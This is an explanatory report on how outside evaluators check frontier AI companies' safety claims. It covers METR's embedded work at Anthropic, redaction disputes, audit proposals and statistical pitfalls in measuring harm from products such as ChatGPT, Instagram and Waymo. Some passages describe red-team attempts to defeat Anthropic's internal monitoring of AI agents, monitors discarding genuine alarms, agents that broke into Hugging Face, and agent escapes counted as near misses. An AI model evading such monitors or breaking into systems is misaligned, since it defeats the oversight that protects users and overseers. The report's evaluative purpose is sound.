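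To look for misuse of the first gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

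That conclusion depends on how many dangerous conversations Claude failed to flag. An outside assessor could estimate the number by planting 200 harmful conversations among the real ones and counting how many Claude flagged. Anthropic seems to have taken the discovery seriously, since it corrected February's risk rating from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the gap implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

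Anyone with a contractor's login could have found this gap in minutes by sending a request that the classifiers should have blocked. Reading Anthropic's safety policy would not have revealed it, because the exception existed only in the software. The February Risk Report would not have revealed it either, because Anthropic hadn't considered the contractor platforms when writing the report.

Knowing which login to try is the hard part. Suppose people can reach a company's models by 40 routes, one of which lacks classifiers. An assessor who tests ten routes at random on each visit has a 25% chance of finding the gap on the first visit, and a 68% chance of finding it within four visits in a year. An assessor with a complete list can test all 40 and find it on the first visit. (The figures in this and later worked examples are invented.) Company staff can help draw up the list, but the assessor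 should also search the network for routes the staff have forgotten.

### Checking whether safeguards work

In a high-access assessment, an outside evaluator has access to the company's internal data, staff and systems. The evaluator can see whether a safeguard is running and investigate unexpected findings, instead of relying on evidence the company has selected.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems to March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. Anthropic said that none was as severe as those it already knew of, which is only partly reassuring because it means the company was already operating with worse ones.

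Anthropic's August report shows why such a monitoring system needs testing. According to Mowshowitz, the monitors' second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. Staff then read roughly 50 cases a week. A policy that promised to monitor internal use would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how much harmful activity goes undetected. An evaluator inside the company can stage a harmful action and check whether any person learns of it.

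Working in a company's offices doesn't guarantee useful access. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

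### Written assurances

An evaluator without inside access can at least ask the company to attest to specific facts. METR did this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR could test the model, but its conclusions also depended on things only OpenAI could see, such as how it had trained the model. METR therefore asked OpenAI to confirm an assurance checklist, like the one METR used that year in its pilot review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

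A company can leave an awkward fact out of a long report without anyone noticing. With a checklist of specific factual questions, the evaluator can tell readers which ones the company refused to answer. The answers are also easier to disprove later than a general claim that risk is low.

A company can still give a wrong answer in good faith. Anthropic corrected what it first told METR about training pressure on its models' written reasoning. Its August 2026 report estimated that training had exposed that reasoning to the process that calculates rewards in between 0.2% (Opus 4.6) and 5.1% (Mythos Preview) of training episodes. Anthropic admitted that it had previously believed it had removed almost every such leak, but then found more. An employee could therefore have sincerely told METR that the problem was solved, and somebody had to examine the training system to learn what had happened.

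### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research acceleration, published on 5 November 2026, tested the method on a much larger scale. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the increase was due to AI. Outsiders can measure how fast released models improve, but they can't easily tell whether a speed-up came from AI or from the company hiring more people and buying more chips.

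METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies meter AI use), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

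METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It stressed that the estimate was uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement behind this used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

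METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. These explanations have different implications, and an assessor with access to only one company can't easily tell which is right.

Working out the cause was even harder. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

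After eleven weeks inside the company, METR could not determine whether Anthropic had passed the factor of 2 in its own safety policy. METR's range is more useful than Anthropic's public statement that the figure was "not yet" 2, because readers can see how uncertain the estimate is. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. More access wouldn't necessarily solve that problem.

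### The argument over redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers of the assessment can see METR's broad conclusions but little of what persuaded it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This justification is stronger than it would be in most industries, because if the danger is that AI progress becomes too fast to manage, publishing methods that speed it up could make the danger worse. Anthropic also let METR publish conclusions that were awkward for the company, which suggests that it wasn't simply removing bad news.

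The objection is that the redacted details are also commercially valuable, so Anthropic would want to hide them from rivals even if it cared nothing about the pace of AI. Readers can therefore infer little about its motives from the redactions. The missing evidence matters most for judging whether progress will accelerate further. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this, and Mowshowitz regretted that the redactions affected this finding in particular.

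Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence is strongest for research methods and weaker for results, such as the share of a team's tasks that AI completes, because results would show rivals that something works but not how to do it. Anthropic could publish many results as changes from an earlier level, and release the methods a year or two later, when rivals would gain less from them. A second team of evaluators could also study the redacted evidence and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates agreed, readers would have more reason to trust both.

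Some evidence suggests that Anthropic redacts more than it needs to. For its August Risk Report, the company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The model judged the section largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents when it could have published an abstract version. It also found another part more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report anyway. The model's criticisms are more credible than its praise, because an Anthropic model is not an independent reviewer.

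### The October 2026 agreement

On 15 October 2026, while the acceleration assessment was under way, Anthropic announced broader terms for METR. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

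Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings but can still require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into each category. A Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

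These terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. In September, for example, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 from outside the company, using five tasks over ten business days.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 evaluation, September 2026 | Remote access to the model, alongside other evidence | Could edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
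| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and staff, for eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information |
| Agreement announced in October 2026 | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; can redact within set categories that it interprets |

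The heavy redactions in November aren't a fair test of the October agreement, because Anthropic had a much wider right to redact that assessment. The first real test will come when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would rather hide and that arguably belongs in one of the categories. If METR can then say that a redaction was unjustified, stretching the definition will at least do some harm to Anthropic's reputation.

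Anthropic compares METR's role inside the company to that of resident bank examiners. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

### Three proposals for regular checks

Companies have so far negotiated most of this access case by case. Researchers have proposed three overlapping ways to make it more systematic, each starting from a different question.

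The narrowest kind of assessment is the compliance review, in which an independent party assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose such reviews in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They compare options for who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how to judge compliance, what to disclose, how the findings should affect the company's decisions, and when to hold reviews. For each question they describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version, so a company could start small. The drawbacks they list include added expense, security risks and possible damage to the company's reputation.

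A compliance review is good at catching missed deadlines and skipped tests. It would have caught the classifiers missing from the contractor platforms only if the reviewer had tried those platforms, because a reviewer who just asked for proof that Anthropic had biological classifiers would have received it. Even a perfect compliance review can't show that a weak rule reduces risk.

Illinois has made part of this idea law. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to independently audit their compliance with the law. Each developer will therefore hire its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

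*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's safety and security claims and also judge its practices against outside standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction. Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI companies, so these authors have an interest in more auditing.

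Their most useful idea for an outsider is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 was the best existing practice when they wrote in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly judge particular systems.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and covers risks across the company.
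- AAL-3 takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes.
- AAL-4 is deep enough for auditors to rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. The level matters because a pass is more informative when the audit is harder to fool. Suppose a company with sound safeguards passes 95% of the time at any level, while a deceptive company with poor ones passes 70% of the time at AAL-1 and 10% at AAL-4. The likelihood ratio for a pass would be about 1.4 at AAL-1 and 9.5 at AAL-4.

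Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This would suit AI companies, since changing one software setting can disable a safeguard the day after an auditor approves it. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would see the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

Embedded assessments would give evaluators the most access. Evaluators would work inside a company continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to give a specific reason. Williams and Freund, whose commentary on Anthropic's rewritten policy was cautiously favourable, helped write this proposal.

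Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators start with three areas: how the company monitors AI agents working inside it, the controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. The company would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt, and how.

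The missing classifiers would probably have fallen outside those three areas, because they concerned misuse by contractors rather than the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues do want assessments to widen later to include a search for problems nobody has thought of. The Anthropic case is a good argument for doing this early, perhaps by letting evaluators spend a tenth of their time on whatever they choose.

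| Proposal | Parts of the claim it can test | Who pays | Who publishes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance reviews (Homewood and colleagues) | Adoption and compliance | Mainly the company | The company chooses how much to disclose | Fees, staff time, security risks |
| Frontier AI auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Adoption, compliance and some effectiveness | They want alternatives to payment by the company | Auditor and company, in summary or redacted form | Deep access, plus new bodies to accredit and check auditors |
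| Embedded assessments (Charnock and colleagues) | Compliance and effectiveness, mainly for AI used inside the company | No fixed model; METR took no fee for its acceleration assessment | The evaluator, at least quarterly | Staff time and exposure of trade secrets |

None of these proposals can establish a net reduction in risk, because that also depends on what other companies do. But an assessor with enough access could find out what the company itself would have done without the change. If a company says that a new rule delayed a dangerous model, the assessor could check its earlier launch plans to see whether it had ever intended to release the model sooner. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could also see whether rivals had changed their plans in response, though confidentiality agreements might stop them from saying so.

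Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, or just over half a person-year. Even at $1 million per person-year, that work would cost roughly what Anthropic earned every four minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Continuous assessment of several areas would cost much more, but a company of that size could still afford it. Qualified evaluators are scarcer, and the company's own experts also have to take time to answer questions.

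### Whom the assessor depends on

A month before the October agreement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

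METR has published several findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which suggests that these ties do not make it useless. But friendships may affect smaller decisions that readers never see, such as which question to drop when time runs short. It would help to ask evaluators to disclose such ties and to avoid evaluating the work of close friends or partners. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, because an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic soon has a reason to go easy on it.

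A company that can choose its evaluator may pick the most lenient one, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five equally careful teams each had an independent 30% chance of approving a doubtful safeguard. A company that could consult them privately, one after another, would have an 83% chance of getting at least one approval. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. A regulator could also assign evaluators at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did, although there may be too few qualified teams for this to make much difference.

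METR avoids the most obvious financial conflict of interest by refusing fees, but that model may not scale, because a charity can subsidise one eleven-week assessment more easily than permanent teams at every leading company. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Companies could, for example, pay into a common fund according to their size, and someone else could use it to hire the evaluators.

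Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR needs continued access, which makes operational dependence hard to avoid. A contract that guaranteed access for two years, whatever the evaluator found, would reduce that dependence until renewal came near, and a legal right of entry would remove most of it.

Disputes over publication also need an arbiter from outside the company. Under the October agreement, Anthropic interprets the categories it may redact, so METR can only complain in public about something it can't describe. An arbiter with the right security clearance could read the disputed passage and decide within a few days. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help fund embedded evaluators and secure their access and independence. The proposal's most important detail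 will be whether a government could keep evaluators inside a company that wanted them to leave.

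## Measuring outcomes in deployed AI products

An evaluator inside a company can find out whether a safeguard is running and how easily it breaks, but not whether fewer people come to harm because of it. For products that millions of people already use, someone can test this more directly by counting the harm before and after a change and then working out how much of the difference the change caused, which is much harder than counting.

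### What can go wrong with before and after

Suppose a chatbot company records 200 dangerous replies in March, installs a filter on 1 April, and records 120 in April. (These figures, and those in the worked examples below, are invented.) The filter may have caused all, some or none of the fall.

The company may have changed what it counts, which can greatly affect the total. Until June 2025, for example, US rules required companies to report even trivial contact involving self-driving cars, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. The regulator then raised the threshold to roughly the one that applies to human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined reports of 736 crashes from before the change and judged 78% too minor for a reasonable person to have told the police. A company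 whose cars drove as before could therefore have reported far fewer crashes under the new rule.

Growing use can hide an improvement. In the same study, police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024. But the taxis drove more than four times as far, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. An AI company's incident count likewise needs to be divided by a measure of use, such as the number of conversations or agent runs.

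Other things may change at the same time as a safety policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model that was meant to improve its responses to people in distress. The company had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks. If fewer users came to harm that autumn, a before-and-after comparison couldn't show which of these measures helped.

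Finally, incident counts tend to fall after an unusually bad year, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a company averages two serious incidents a year and rewrites its safety rules after a year with five. Even if the new rules do nothing, the next year will have fewer than five incidents about 95% of the time. Companies often change their rules after a scandal, so before-and-after comparisons tend to make the changes look more effective than they were.

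### Three better designs

A comparison group is a similar set of users who don't get the change. Suppose a company installs a safety filter in Canada but not in Australia. Dangerous replies fall from 50 to 30 per 100,000 conversations in Canada, and from 50 to 40 in Australia. Because the rate fell by 10 in Australia without the filter, the filter accounts for only 10 of the 20-point fall in Canada. This assumes that the two countries' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is less likely if the company chose Canada for a reason.

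In a staggered rollout, different groups get the change on different dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. If a new safety filter reaches Canada in January, Australia in March and Ireland in May, and dangerous replies drop in each country just after its own date, an event that affected all three at once can't explain the drops. Companies often release features gradually anyway, so this takes little extra work. But they should randomise the order, because if the country with the worst recent figures goes first, a return to average will look like an effect of the filter.

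Random withholding is the strongest design. The company randomly picks 10% of users and leaves them without the filter for a month. The two groups should be alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure. Random assignment made the Gujarat audit trial convincing for the same reason.

Withholding a safeguard from some users to measure its effect could leave suicidal users without protection. This is a decisive objection if the company already knows that the safeguard works, but a weaker one if it doesn't know or would have taken a month to reach everyone anyway. The company can also compare two versions of a safeguard instead of giving some users none, and stop early if one version is clearly worse.

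Large companies have enough users to run such tests even for fairly unusual problems. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1,500 people in a group of a million. If the old model replied badly to 10% of them in one such group and the new model to 3.5% in another, the company would expect about 150 bad outcomes in the first group and 50 in the second, a gap that chance would almost never produce. With 10,000 users in each group, it would expect about 1.5 and 0.5, a gap too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

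### OpenAI's 65 to 80%

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that its update had cut undesired replies in sensitive mental-health conversations by 65–80%. It published three sets of results, which vary more widely than that range. The reductions below for the automated tests are calculated from the pass rates OpenAI reported.

| Subject | Live conversations, against August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' grading, against the older GPT-4o |
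|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The headline result comes from the live conversations, which are the closest of the three to what users experience. They are also the hardest to assess, because OpenAI didn't state who or what graded them, or how many it sampled. A reply counted as undesired if it didn't fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines. OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model, so part of the gain may show only that the model had learned the grading criteria.

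In the automated tests, language models graded replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A model with different weaknesses would score better on such tests even if it were no better overall. OpenAI did run the August model afresh on the new tests, which guards against bad luck in its earlier replies, but not against the selection of questions that were unusually hard for it. On two older self-harm tests, failures fell by less than half.

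The addendum also reports that the new model did slightly worse on a test about extremism and gave false answers to factual questions slightly more often. A company that measured only the behaviour it had set out to fix would have missed both changes.

The clinicians' grading is the most informative evidence of the three. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental-health situations and found 39–52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, so their figures can't confirm a reduction measured against August's GPT-5. OpenAI calls the clinicians independent, but they belong to a network it set up, and members of that network also advised on the work and wrote examples of ideal answers.

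The experts' lower figures don't necessarily contradict the headline, because unreliable grading makes a real improvement look smaller. OpenAI reports that the experts agreed 71–77% of the time. Suppose each grader misjudges 15% of replies, in either direction. Two graders would then agree about 75% of the time. A true fall in bad replies from 40% to 10% (a 75% reduction) would look like a fall from 43% to 22% (a 49% reduction).

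Outsiders therefore have decent evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved, but weak evidence that they improved as much as OpenAI said. None of this evidence shows how many people were spared harm, and harm to people is closer to what several attorneys general are suing OpenAI over.

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, argued in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that OpenAI should report regularly on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data. He gave the company some credit for estimating how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, but objected that it had left out earlier figures that would show whether things were getting better.

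That criticism is fair for the estimates of how common these problems are, which cover only one period. But publishing every quarter wouldn't be enough if OpenAI kept changing how it counts, and the company warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. Whenever it changes its method, it could apply both the old and new methods to the same month's conversations, so that readers could see how much of any difference came from the counting.

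In May 2026, OpenAI described another measure, "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. It compared replies with and without the summaries and found that everyday conversations stayed broadly the same and that users had no meaningful preference between the two. This comparison separates the effect of the summaries from other changes better than a before-and-after count does. But the testing was again internal, so outsiders could not verify the results.

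### Outside tests of Instagram's teen protections

Testers can sometimes check a safety feature without the company's help, because anyone can open an account. In September 2024, Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram, with private profiles and restricted messaging by default, and said the accounts would give parents "peace of mind". A year later, Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reported how well Instagram's safety tools worked.

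The testers were Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group, and Arturo Béjar, whom The Independent describes as a former employee and whistleblower. They set up accounts for imaginary teenagers, supervising parents and people trying to contact children. They tried the tools on new accounts and again two weeks later. Meta's website listed 53 safety features, of which they tested 47:

- Eight (17%) worked as advertised.
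- Nine (19%) reduced harm but had notable limitations.
- Thirty (64%) were ineffective or no longer available.

Meta called the findings "dangerously speculative", according to the San Antonio Observer, and said that Teen Accounts led the industry in protections. But Reuters confirmed some of the findings through its own tests and internal Meta documents. tech360.tv reports that Meta had blocked searches for "skinny thighs", but searching for the phrase without the space from a teenager's test account still returned anorexia-related content. Meta's safety staff had also warned that the company had failed to maintain its systems for detecting content about eating disorders and self-harm.

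Fairplay and its partners campaign for stricter laws, so they had a reason to look for failures. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the section on legislation, and others can easily repeat its method, which makes the results more credible. The 17% figure is still a poor measure of how safe Instagram is, because it gives every tool the same weight, and one tool that reliably keeps strangers away could protect teenagers more than ten minor ones.

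Researchers from New York University and Northeastern University published a wider audit in 2026. They spent seven months testing child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online*. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* lists their two tests: whether each feature works as described, and whether a child can realistically use it. Only 35 of the 86 features passed both. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that 66% of Instagram's 29 features failed, as did 73% of Snapchat's, 55% of YouTube's and 50% of TikTok's.

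The apparent rise in Instagram's failure rate from 64% to 66% doesn't show a trend, because the 2026 audit left out parental controls and counted features as failures even if they were merely hard to find.

Meta called the new audit "fundamentally flawed". The researchers had posted bullying comments between teen accounts and never saw the promised prompt to reconsider. Instagram replied that the prompt isn't meant to appear when the two users follow each other. If the test accounts followed each other, the test may be at fault, and another test could settle the matter. The researchers also objected that an adult can freely message a teenager who writes first. Meta said this was intended, so that disagreement is about what the protection should do, which a test can't settle.

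Meta also claimed that teenagers with these accounts see less sensitive content, get less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. Those results would be better evidence about harm than a count of working tools, and they could be true even if many of the tools are broken. But Meta holds the data needed to check them. It also enrolled all teenagers automatically, so unless it did this in stages, there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without Teen Accounts.

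### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020.

Waymo calculated its crash figures itself, but outsiders can check much more of them than of OpenAI's or Meta's figures. Companies must report crashes of their self-driving cars to the regulator, NHTSA. Waymo publishes its mileage by area, a list of its crashes with the official report numbers, and its method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, used this method.

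A reader can also check how much the result depends on Waymo's assumptions. Police never hear about roughly a third of human drivers' injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with unreported crashes differently. They removed duplicates from the mandatory reports for July 2021 to December 2024, and all three judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities. The rate for injury crashes was 81% lower. This figure is based on only 14 crashes, but if all seven crashes of unknown severity had also injured someone, the rate would still have been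 72% lower.

The two analyses aren't fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's mileage. An error in that mileage, like the missing miles behind Tesla's Autosteer figure, would distort both. Nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they are required to report crashes but not miles, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains. IIHS wants NHTSA to require both.

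Most of the criticism concerns the human benchmark. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), the engineer Henry Liu objects that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on slow city streets. Both analyses leave out motorways, which partly answers his objection. But 48% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has the mileage figures needed to correct for this difference.

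Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, so there are fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. This must explain some of the fall in injuries, but probably not most of it, because Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off. Waymo's airbags work even when the car is empty.

Another objection is that robotaxis replace professional drivers, not average ones. This is right in principle, since the benefit of a robotaxi depends on who would otherwise have driven. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* says the city's taxis and other for-hire cars are 14 times safer than its average driver. According to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*, the report behind that figure also found that Waymo's cars have crashes causing death or serious injury at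 1.5 times the rate of those vehicles. However, City Journal points out that the 14-times figure combines two sources that define a serious injury differently, and the same mismatch may affect the 1.5. Waymo replies that no public data exist for a proper comparison with taxi drivers.

A robotaxi can also add journeys that nobody would otherwise have made. Waymo's figures leave a wide margin for these extra journeys, at least for injuries. Ignoring any effect on other traffic, injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

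Waymo combines results from many versions of its software, which is the most important limitation for anyone judging a safety change. Zipper quotes Phil Koopman, another engineer, who wants companies to restart their mileage count after each major update. Waymo says it doesn't split the data because smaller samples reveal less. At Waymo's usual rate, a version that drove 20 million miles would have about 13 injury crashes. If the next version were 20% safer, it would have about 11 over the same distance, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but not that any particular update or rule made them safer.

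### When serious incidents are rare

Suppose serious incidents average two a year and none occurs in the year after a policy change. If incidents happen independently, the chance of a year without any is e⁻², or about 14%, if the change did nothing. If the change halved the rate, the chance is e⁻¹, or about 37%. A year without incidents is therefore 2.7 times as likely if the change halved the rate. An outsider who initially saw a 40% chance that the change halved the rate, and otherwise expected no effect, should raise that estimate to 64%. A second year without incidents would raise it to 83%, provided that product use and everything else that affects the rate stayed the same.

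A similar calculation bounds the failure rate of a barrier that has never failed in testing. If a barrier fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it survives *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. The bound is about 1% after 300 attempts and 0.1% after 3,000, which would still allow about 100 failures in 100,000 real uses. It holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble real use, so repeating one attack 3,000 times may reveal little more than trying it once.

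This quickly becomes a problem when measuring deaths, even for Waymo. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, according to Zipper. By the rule above, a company's cars would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, at the 95% level, that their death rate is lower.

By January 2026, Waymo had driven about 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, though it wasn't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher, noted that this gives a higher death rate than the American average. But average driving would produce about 1.6 deaths over that distance, and two or more about 47% of the time. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo because it divides deaths in crashes that involved other vehicles by Waymo's miles alone, whereas the national figure includes every vehicle's miles. Koopman estimates that a clear answer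 needs about two billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

### Stand-ins for catastrophe

Even ten years without a catastrophe would only rule out an annual probability above about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Companies and regulators therefore have to measure more frequent events, such as failures in safeguard tests or near misses like an AI agent's escape.

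Near misses provide far more data than disasters do. If a company had 80 escapes one year and 40 the next, with the same number of runs, chance would almost never explain the fall. But if each escape had also become three times as likely to lead to disaster because the models were more capable, the total danger would have risen by half. Conversely, a company that starts monitoring more closely will find more near misses even if its systems are getting safer.

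Researchers can check how well a stand-in measure tracks harm when they can count both, as they can with car crashes. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but 76% fewer injury crashes. Someone who used the first figure to estimate the second would have got the direction right but underestimated the difference by more than half. Researchers can't make the same comparison between escapes and catastrophes, because they can't count the catastrophes.

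Safeguard tests also don't measure harm directly. Suppose a company improves its filter so that 1% of requests for help with a biological weapon get through instead of 10%. If the number and skill of the people asking stay the same, the danger through that model falls tenfold, but the test results would be the same even if everyone the filter turned away got the same help from a rival's model.
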